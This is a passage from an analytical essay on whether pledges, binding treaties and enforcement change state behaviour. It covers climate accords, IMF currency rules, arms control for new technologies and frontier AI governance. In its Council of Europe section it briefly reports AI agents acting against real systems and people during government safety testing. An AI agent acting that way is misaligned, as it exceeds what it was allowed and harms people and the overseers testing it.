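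Pledges are easier to join than binding targets, but also easier to leave. Lawrence and Wong favour binding targets, but they accept that the United States would very likely never have joined an agreement that included them, even if such targets might have been harder to abandon. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol despite having a binding target. It is too early to tell whether other countries will follow the American example. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that every other major economy either cut its emissions or slowed their growth in 2025. But the climate scientist Johan Rockström expects other governments to ease off when the largest historical emitter does so little.

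### Whether pledges gather where restraint is cheap

Critics reply that governments pledge what is easy for them to do. The North Sea states kept their promise on phosphorus but not on nitrogen. Under Paris, the targets for 2030 and 2035 would lower projected warming by only 0.1°C more than existing policies, and some countries have set targets so weak that they are already on course to beat them. Promises to reach net-zero emissions around mid-century go much further and bring Climate Action Tracker's projection down to 2.1°C or less, but the politicians who made them will be out of office by then. Lawrence and Wong add that when states have really wanted to change behaviour, as with ozone, trade and arms control, they have used binding rules.

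Victor made part of this criticism himself in *Enforcing International Law*, where he argued that the apparent success of soft enforcement in environmental treaties is misleading and does not carry over to global warming. A treaty that asks for little gives its parties little reason to cheat, so their compliance doesn't show how they would behave under a demanding one. This is compatible with his praise for pledges if governments use pledges while they are finding out how burdensome restraint is, and enforcement once they know and are tempted to avoid the burden.

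Defenders of pledges can answer that states also tend to accept binding rules where restraint is cheap. States accepted binding rules on CFCs when they expected tolerable substitutes, and refused them on carbon. If cost decides whether governments accept either pledges or binding rules, a weak pledge does not show that they would have accepted a stronger treaty. Restraint can also become cheaper, as when each country that installs solar panels helps lower their price for the next. Setting new targets every five years gives governments a regular chance to pledge more as prices fall.

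The answer holds only if governments come back and promise more, which they have so far largely failed to do under Paris. The ministers who met in London in 1987 also had help that climate negotiators lack. Six of the eight North Sea states belonged to the European Community, which could turn a declaration into law and take a member to court for ignoring it. The Paris Agreement has nearly 200 parties and no legislature above them.

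## Whether legal form and enforcement change what states do

Few critics dispute Chayes and Chayes's claim that states keep most of their treaties. But if those treaties require little, states might keep them even if law and punishment had no effect.

### The selection problem

A low count of violations is weak evidence that a treaty changes what states do unless one also knows the treaty's depth. Depth is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member compares concerts in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, with concerts in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse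 less may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

In one model of a tariff treaty, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a deal. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only penalty for cheating is a return to high tariffs. Each country must threaten two rounds of them to protect a cut of 5%, and even a threat never to cooperate again cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper cuts need heavier penalties whenever temptation grows in this way.

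Some of the history supports the idea that agreements need stronger enforcement when they require states to change more. The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missile launchers but let the number of American and Soviet nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, close to what both sides already planned. When governments agreed on deeper trade liberalisation in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement. A country accused of breaking the older trade rules could veto the ruling against it, whereas a World Trade Organization ruling stands unless every member rejects it. The Washington naval treaty required more than most arms agreements but had no penalties, and its parties broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons.

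The INF Treaty and the first strategic arms reduction treaty were deep and had no penalties either. Downs and colleagues reply that Soviet politics had changed so much by then that nobody can say what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because anyone defending it can call a treaty shallow whenever states comply. They consider the Montreal Protocol shallow because most of the cuts in CFCs came before ratification. But Dugoua found that work on substitutes took off only after governments signed, which suggests that they dismissed the protocol too quickly.

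### The argument over currency controls

To measure a treaty's effect, a researcher needs to know how its members would have behaved if they had not joined. Political scientists have debated this most closely over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, for example by limiting purchases of foreign currency to pay for imports. It cannot formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF does not directly reward countries for making it or punish those that refuse.

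Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than similar countries that had not. She argued that a government that accepts the article risks its reputation with investors if it later reverses its policy.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) uses the same data, on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and finds that most of the change came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually pressed countries to lift their restrictions before urging them to sign. Comparing signatories with other countries therefore mixes any effect of signing with differences that already existed.

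Researchers can adjust directly for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth, but not for a government's enthusiasm for open markets. Von Stein therefore models the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together. If countries that are unexpectedly keen to sign are also unexpectedly reluctant to restrict payments, she attributes part of their restraint to unmeasured motives. She estimates that the commitment lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points for countries in their first year without them, and by almost nothing after that. She concludes that Article VIII mainly screens out countries that do not intend to comply, because the effort of qualifying deters them.

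In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answer that a treaty can both screen its signatories and constrain them. A government that expects a breach to damage its reputation has good reason to lift restrictions before signing, so the early fall in restrictions may be an effect of the treaty. They also found a technical fault in Von Stein's model. It includes a marker for the years after signature, which perfectly predicts that a country has signed, and under that condition the method has no valid solution. When they removed only her correction for unmeasured motives, the 13-point estimate rose to just about 16. Most of the gap between her result and the original one therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

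Their own analysis used matching. For each of 66 cases in which a country signed, they looked for a period in another country with a similar economy, the same recent record of restrictions and similar signs of enthusiasm for open markets, such as membership of the world trade agreement. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the cases, depending on how they filled gaps in the data.

| Comparison of signatories with non-signatories | Reduction in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points |
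|---|---|
| Raw rates in the data (26% against 76%) | 50 |
| Simmons, allowing for measured differences | Up to 27 |
| Von Stein, allowing for unmeasured motives as well | 13 in the first year without restrictions, then close to zero |
| Simmons and Hopkins, with matched countries | 18 in the year of signing, 24 in the next |

The last figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. It also applies to an unusual group. In one of the matched samples, 66% of the signatories still had restrictions in the year before they signed, about twice the rate von Stein reports for all signatories at that stage. A commitment could have the largest effect on countries that sign before they liberalise, because they have more left to change. Matching also cannot control for unmeasured motives. In a later study, also based on matching, Warren and his co-authors found that compliance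 with the article depends partly on whether the government has since moved to the left or the right, which suggests that the commitment does not fully constrain a new government with different aims.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Article VIII is one clause of one treaty, but Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to collect every statistical study of what treaties among three or more countries have achieved. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, then pooled the results of the 82 with the better methods.

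Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that the world trade agreement was linked to less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was linked to more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

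The title of the original article is stronger than its evidence. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many of the treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. The way the team pooled results may also make trade treaties look more effective relative to others. To combine results as different as tonnes of sulphur and rates of torture, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by the uncertainty around it. A small effect can score highly if the data are plentiful, and trade economists have records of flows between thousands of pairs of countries.

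The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no detectable difference. Only enforcement provisions did, such as financial sanctions on a country or its expulsion from a treaty body. The team had planned to compare treaties by enforcement mechanism before seeing the data, and listed this comparison in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

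But few treaties outside trade and finance have such provisions. Downs and colleagues wanted to compare enforcement with depth directly, but used a less direct test because strongly enforced agreements were too rare. With so few cases, one or two successful treaties can produce the whole association. The Montreal Protocol, for example, had payments and profitable substitutes as well as trade penalties, but in a statistical comparison of this kind its success would be attributed to the penalties.

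Selection affects how agreements are designed as well as who joins them. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. It would look less useful than it is if they add penalties where the temptation to cheat is greatest. The finding is a reason to take enforcement seriously, but it is far from showing that adding a penalty to a weak treaty would make the treaty work.

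### What Kyoto did to emissions

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets but had an ineffective penalty, making it a rare case of legal obligation with almost no enforcement. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated how ratifying a target affected a country's emissions.

Countries that expected to cut emissions easily were more likely to accept a Kyoto target, so simply comparing countries with and without targets would exaggerate the effect of having one. One study used membership of the International Criminal Court to correct for this. Countries that join the court are generally more willing to make international commitments, which makes them more likely to have accepted a Kyoto target, but membership has no obvious direct effect on their emissions. If membership is related to emissions only through Kyoto, differences in emissions between members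 and non-members can be used to estimate Kyoto's effect.

On this estimate, a Kyoto target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which covers the emissions caused by everything its people consume and invest in, including imports. In a companion study of trade flows, Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had caused leakage, because targets raised the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by around 8% and the carbon intensity of those imports by about 3%.

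Felbermayr (2018) later concluded that Kyoto changed outcomes despite its lack of enforcement. The 7% figure supports this conclusion only if court membership is linked to emissions only through Kyoto. That is doubtful for Europe, where nearly every government joined the court, accepted a Kyoto target and, from 2005, took part in the European Union's emissions trading system. European law is backed by courts and fines, so some of the effect may come from enforcement at the European level. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001, only months before most countries ratified their targets, is another possible explanation for the rise in imported carbon.

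### Experiments that assign the rules

In a laboratory, the researcher decides who plays under which rules, so players can't choose their own. Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg have used this approach to study climate agreements. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), 400 students in Germany played in groups of ten for real money. Each had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool, plus a separate €20. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15 of the €20 to a "catastrophe".

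If all ten players give 15 chips, each pays €6, receives €7.50 and finishes with €32.50. If nobody gives anything, each finishes with €16. A player who expects the others to give exactly 135 chips is better off supplying the missing 15, which costs €6 and prevents a loss of €15. The players could announce beforehand how much they intended to give, but their announcements were not binding. Most groups nevertheless reached the threshold of 150 chips. Groups did about as well when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

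Cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain and could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Each chip above 100 then cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Contributing that chip cost a player €1 and was worth only 20 cents to them, 15 from the reduced risk plus the usual 5, although it was worth €2 to the group as a whole. Players therefore earned more by free-riding again, and they announced good intentions but did not carry them out. In a follow-up published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that groups often succeeded when it was narrow. A pledge was enough when each player had a reason to contribute once the others did, and better science could sometimes provide that reason without any penalty.

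*An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations* (2016) tested the Paris Agreement's method on groups of anonymous students, some of which reviewed their members' efforts. Review led the students to propose higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they gave. This result is close to the record of climate pledges since 2015, though the students faced none of the public pressure that defenders of Paris rely on.

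A third experiment, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), concerned the penalty that Barrett favours. Groups could choose whether to make the benefits of trade depend on contributions to a shared good. Contributions rose when groups linked the two, but this may again reflect selection, since the groups that chose the link may have been the ones most willing to contribute anyway.

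Students in such experiments risk the price of a few meals, decide alone and finish within a couple of hours. A government must answer to a legislature and to industries that will lose money, and it will deal with the same rivals for decades. With billions at stake, states might try harder than students to avoid a catastrophe, or be more tempted to let others pay for preventing it. The experiments are most useful for showing which incentives undermine cooperation even among people with no lobbyists and no history of conflict, but they are a poor guide to how large any effect would be between states.

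### Legal form without enforcement

None of this research compares a binding rule with a pledge with the same content. The students could not ratify anything, so the experiments test incentives and penalties, not legal obligation. The studies of the IMF and Kyoto compare countries that accepted a legal commitment with countries that did not. If the commitment changed behaviour, the cause could be its legal status or simply that it was a public promise.

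The timing of treaty effects offers some evidence on whether legal force matters. In his summary for Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports that studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signature, much smaller ones from ratification and none from entry into force. If legal obligation caused these effects, they should grow as the treaty becomes binding. Hoffman infers that treaties work through the negotiations and the norms they create, which a political declaration might provide equally well. But legal obligation could also produce early effects, because people act on laws they expect, as the makers of CFC substitutes did.

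The evidence supports at most a moderate effect of binding form on its own. Where researchers have found an effect, either the commitment was fairly easy to keep, as with currency rules that many countries had already adopted, or part of the burden moved elsewhere, as with Kyoto. The case for enforcement is also incomplete, but the tariff model, the pooled studies and the experiment on trade links all support it. A government that wants a demanding limit to last should therefore care more about the consequences for a state that breaks it than about whether it is legally binding.

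## Earlier agreements on new technologies, from space weapons to autonomous weapons

The officials who negotiated over currency rules and national emissions were familiar with those subjects. When a technology is still developing, few companies or generals depend on it, so a ban may disrupt little. But nobody knows how valuable the technology will become, so a government may be reluctant to give up something its rivals could later want. States have negotiated over at least five such technologies since the 1960s and have agreed to binding rules on two.

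### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear weapons in orbit, which they could have built but had little reason to want. A bomb in orbit passes over any one target only now and then, and its owner cannot easily service it. Missiles in silos and submarines could hit the same targets within about half an hour, at lower cost and under closer control. In September 1962 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that his country had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly, with both superpowers in favour, called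 on all states not to do so. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty turned that pledge into law, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 0.

Compliance was hard to check. The treaty lets parties visit one another's stations on the Moon but not one another's satellites, and radar could track a satellite but not show what was inside it. The Soviet Union also kept the closest legal alternative to the banned weapons. In November 1967, weeks after the treaty took effect, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be testing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing one circuit. It could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. McNamara argued that this did not break the treaty, and the Soviet Union kept such missiles in service until the early 1980s.

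An agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires states to give up, can change decades after they sign it. States may now be giving up more by observing the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to station in orbit for use against satellites. Russia denied it, and in April vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban. Such a weapon could disable large numbers of satellites with little warning. That ability hardly mattered in 1967, when there were few satellites to destroy.

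### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some were working on lasers that would damage soldiers' eyes. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with a separate protocol for each type. In October 1995, its parties adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. They adopted it by consensus, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

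The US Defense Department had resisted a ban, partly because it feared losing its rangefinders and bomb-guidance lasers. The ban's wording met that concern by exempting accidental blinding by other lasers and permitting the use of lasers against optical equipment. The United States changed its position in September 1995, and its army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable blinding laser at arms fairs that year, so the ban did require some states to give something up. But soldiers had many other ways to disable an enemy, and lasers that only dazzle stayed legal.

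The protocol has no inspectors, and an inspector could hardly judge what a laser's designer had intended. The lack of inspections mattered little because states had almost nothing to gain from cheating. Revulsion at the weapons also played a part, which none of the four explanations covers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had held expert meetings on the weapons since 1989 and argued that deliberate blinding was unacceptable in any war.

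Landmines also caused revulsion and had injured far more people than blinding lasers, but many armies relied on them. The conference that banned the lasers could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, and in 1996 it settled for tighter restrictions. Governments that wanted a ban then negotiated one outside the convention, in the Ottawa treaty of 1997.

### Human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned child. Almost no government wanted to allow it, so governments would have given up practically nothing by banning it.

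The talks failed because countries disagreed about a second use of cloning. Scientists hoped to take stem cells from cloned human embryos for medical research. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries wanted to ban this as well, because it destroys the embryo and because they thought a ban on reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of the research. Belgium, Britain, China and others wanted each country to decide for itself. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

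The General Assembly settled for a declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so a government that permits research cloning can argue that its rules are compatible with both. Britain voted against the declaration and continued to permit the research.

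In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells and then human cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. This gave researchers much of what they had wanted from cloning. UNESCO's bioethics committee reopened the question of a cloning treaty in 2008, but governments still did not agree on one. The dispute had been about the moral status of embryos, which a new way of making cells did not settle. Many countries had also banned reproductive cloning in their own laws by then, so a treaty was less urgent.

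### State conduct in cyberspace

The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, by a defence adviser, traces the talks on what governments may do to one another's computer networks. A UN expert group first met in 2004. In 2015 it agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. The norms say, for example, that states should not attack critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. The next group broke down in 2017 over how self-defence and the laws of war apply in cyberspace. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival forums, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and a permanent UN body has since taken over the work, but the norms remain non-binding.

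The norms on computer intrusion have the wide participation that defenders of pledges expect, but there is little sign of restraint. In December 2015, months after Russia's expert had joined the consensus on the norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Computer intrusion is a cheap way to spy and prepare for war, and states have no equivalent substitute. A victim can often work out who attacked it, but publishing the evidence may reveal how its own spies found out. The column nevertheless considers the norms worthwhile because they build habits of consultation and a common language.

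Russia has proposed a treaty on state conduct in cyberspace since the late 1990s, and the United States has usually replied that existing law is enough. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly did adopt a binding convention on cybercrime, without a vote. It requires states to prosecute private hackers and share evidence, but does not restrict what their own intelligence services do abroad.

### Autonomous weapons

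The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches it on may not know what it will hit, when or where. A remote-controlled drone does not count, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

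Informal meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, and the expert group has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its instructions have become slightly firmer. In 2021 states told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia had first forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI.

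UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Estimates of support depend on how support is defined. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution on negotiating an instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. But Stop Killer Robots (2026) could name only a little over 70 states that were ready to start negotiating from the expert group's text, 66 of them among the CCW's 128 parties.

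#### The arguments

The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reports the opponents' main argument, that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapons they use. The United States prefers guidelines and proposed five years of talks on a non-binding text. In a 2018 paper to the expert group, it also argued that autonomy could spare civilians, for instance by making strikes more accurate or by letting munitions disable themselves when they lose their target.

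The ICRC replies that existing law does not deal adequately with weapons whose effects the user cannot foresee. A commander who does not know where or when a strike will happen can hardly judge whether it will harm too many civilians. An ICRC legal adviser told WGCU that a machine may not recognise when a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender and is therefore protected by law. Human rights groups add that the technology is getting cheaper and will spread to armed groups and repressive governments. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

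Neither side can yet prove its claim about civilian casualties, because armies have rarely used fully autonomous weapons and publish little about them. The legal argument is easier to assess. If existing law already required everything in the proposed treaty, the treaty would place no new restrictions on its opponents. Their resistance to a clause on human review of targets suggests they expect the treaty to restrict them further.

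Armies probably resist limits on autonomous weapons because of jamming. An enemy that jams the radio link can stop a remotely piloted drone, but not one that finds its own target. Armies in Ukraine partly get around this by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep a person in control but limit the drones' range. A limit on autonomy would also be hard to check. A software change can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, and an inspector could find that change only by examining code the army wants to keep secret.

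#### The conference of November 2026

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block them. Russia has blocked decisions on procedure as well as substance. In 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if observers faced restrictions, so the parties held their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). When the five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda.

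Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on new rules, and a majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, traces how the text changed.

| Time | Task in the draft decision |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol |
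| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties adopted a text before dawn on 21 November. It gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. An advocate quoted by WFTV called it "pushing the can down the road". The group's 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, and the new one extends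 to a complete instrument. The instrument's legal status remains undecided, and Russia or the United States can still veto a binding one.

Reports disagree about France and Germany. WGCU lists them among the supporters of a timetable for binding rules, whereas Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian, lists them among the opponents. The most likely explanation is that they and Britain proposed negotiations that would leave the legal status of the outcome open, as a campaigner says in the Straits Times. Antena 3 also reports that diplomats accused Russia of bad faith but credited the American delegates with looking for a compromise. It lists China and Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's position is hard to explain by its having little to lose, since few armies depend on drones as much. China may have found its position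 easy to take because Russia was certain to object.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so the major powers could block the autonomous weapons treaty that most states wanted. The rule doesn't explain why they objected, since the CCW banned blinding laser weapons under the same rule. States could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with the Ottawa treaty on landmines, and some campaigners now want this. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa treaty, although the United States gradually reduced its stocks of mines. It sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated outside the CCW would bind many states, but probably few of those with the most advanced weapons.

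### How the explanations fare

| | Restriction | Cost to the states most affected | Substitute | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in orbit (1967) | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Low at the time | Missiles on land and in submarines | Weak | Binding |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | No lasers designed to blind | Low | Other weapons, dazzling lasers | Almost none | Binding |
| Human cloning (2005) | All cloning contrary to human dignity | None for cloned children, high for research | None for research until 2006–07 | Difficult | Declaration |
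| Cyberspace (2015) | No attacks on critical infrastructure, among other norms | High if obeyed | None | Slow, and exposes intelligence | Voluntary norms |
| Autonomous weapons (2026) | Undecided | High | Partial | Very difficult | Talks until 2028 |

The substitutes view, that states give up weapons they can replace, fits these cases best. States accepted bans on weapons in orbit and on blinding lasers when they had other ways to fight. They have so far refused binding limits on cyber operations and autonomous weapons, which are harder to replace. But the comparison may make this view look stronger than it is, because it is easy to call a weapon unimportant once states have given it up.

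Both binding agreements lacked good verification, so states do not need it to accept bans that require them to give up little. Verification would matter more for a strict limit on cyber operations or autonomous weapons, but the opponents' main public argument in Geneva was about existing law, not inspections. Negotiators did not use trade penalties or payments to reluctant states in any of the five cases, so the cases provide no evidence on whether these measures work. Pledges have a mixed record of leading to treaties. The pledge on orbital weapons led to one within four years, but the cyber norms are still voluntary after eleven.

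None of the four explanations accounts for the failure to agree on a cloning treaty. They all concern whether each government will accept the burden of a limit, and they apply only when governments already know what they want to limit. Nearly every government wanted to ban the same kind of cloning, but they could not agree on what else the treaty should cover.

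## What states and companies have agreed on frontier AI so far

Governments have not agreed on what a limit on frontier AI would restrict, just as they did not agree on the scope of a cloning ban. Nearly everything they have signed is a pledge, and most of it concerns testing, sharing information and further talks. The main exception is a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which requires little of its parties and had none as of March 2026.

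### The summit texts

The earliest intergovernmental texts on AI set out general principles. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation in 2019, and the G20 group of large economies based its own principles on it. In 2021, 193 countries accepted a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. None of these texts creates a legal obligation, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). Since 2023, governments have also held AI summits, initially about the dangers of the most capable models.

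| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and governments should study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders' text); 27 countries and the EU (ministers' text) | Cooperation on safety research, and an intention to define thresholds of severe risk |
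| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI and its economic benefits, with voluntary measures on safety |

All four summits produced political declarations, and a government that ignores one faces only criticism. The ministers in Seoul came closest to discussing a limit. They intended to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards and develop proposals before the Paris summit. China attended but did not endorse their text, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because it found it vague on global governance and weak on national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned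 in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi text, which was mainly about spreading the technology.

### The companies' commitments in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, test them against that threshold, and publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

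Keeping that last promise could be very costly, because a company would have to give up a product that its competitors might still sell. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it, much as countries write their own climate plans under the Paris Agreement. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them. Only about a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by early 2025.

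California has since made parts of the commitments law. A 2025 statute, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). As in the North Sea, law followed voluntary promises. But SB 53 gives California no obligations to other countries, and the state can repeal it without consulting them.

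### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They publish a yearly summary of the evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI or places any duty on states.

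Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay also opposed. A similar scientific body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, worked for four years before governments adopted the first climate convention. Its reports gave negotiators a common set of facts but did not settle who should cut emissions.

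### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Golpayegani and colleagues count 18 countries and the EU among the signatories. Britain, Switzerland, Ukraine, Canada and Japan have signed, and the United States signed under President Biden.

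Parties to the convention must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a country whose laws already do this has nothing to change. Parties must also have procedures for assessing risks, give people who suffer harm a way to complain, and report to a conference of the parties. They must consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban, but they need not ban any. The convention has no court and no penalties, and parties settle disputes by negotiation.

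Several exemptions matter for frontier AI:

- The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may choose between applying the same duties and addressing the risks by other means.
- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as it respects international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether.
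- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A private company training a new model could therefore fall largely outside the convention, though some harm can occur at this stage. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and two developers described AI agents that had acted against real systems and people during testing. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten rounds of tests. The convention's exception for harmful testing might cover these cases, but each government would interpret it for its own companies.

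The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. None had ratified it by March 2026, so it was not yet binding on anyone and could not enter into force before July 2026. It would bind the states that ratify it, but its obligations are shallow, and there is no evidence yet that even a shallow treaty on AI can attract ratifications quickly. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, but China was not among them, and none came from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. American negotiators pressed for the optional rule on private companies, a concession that made the treaty easier to sign but reduced what it could achieve.

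### New calls and accords in autumn 2026

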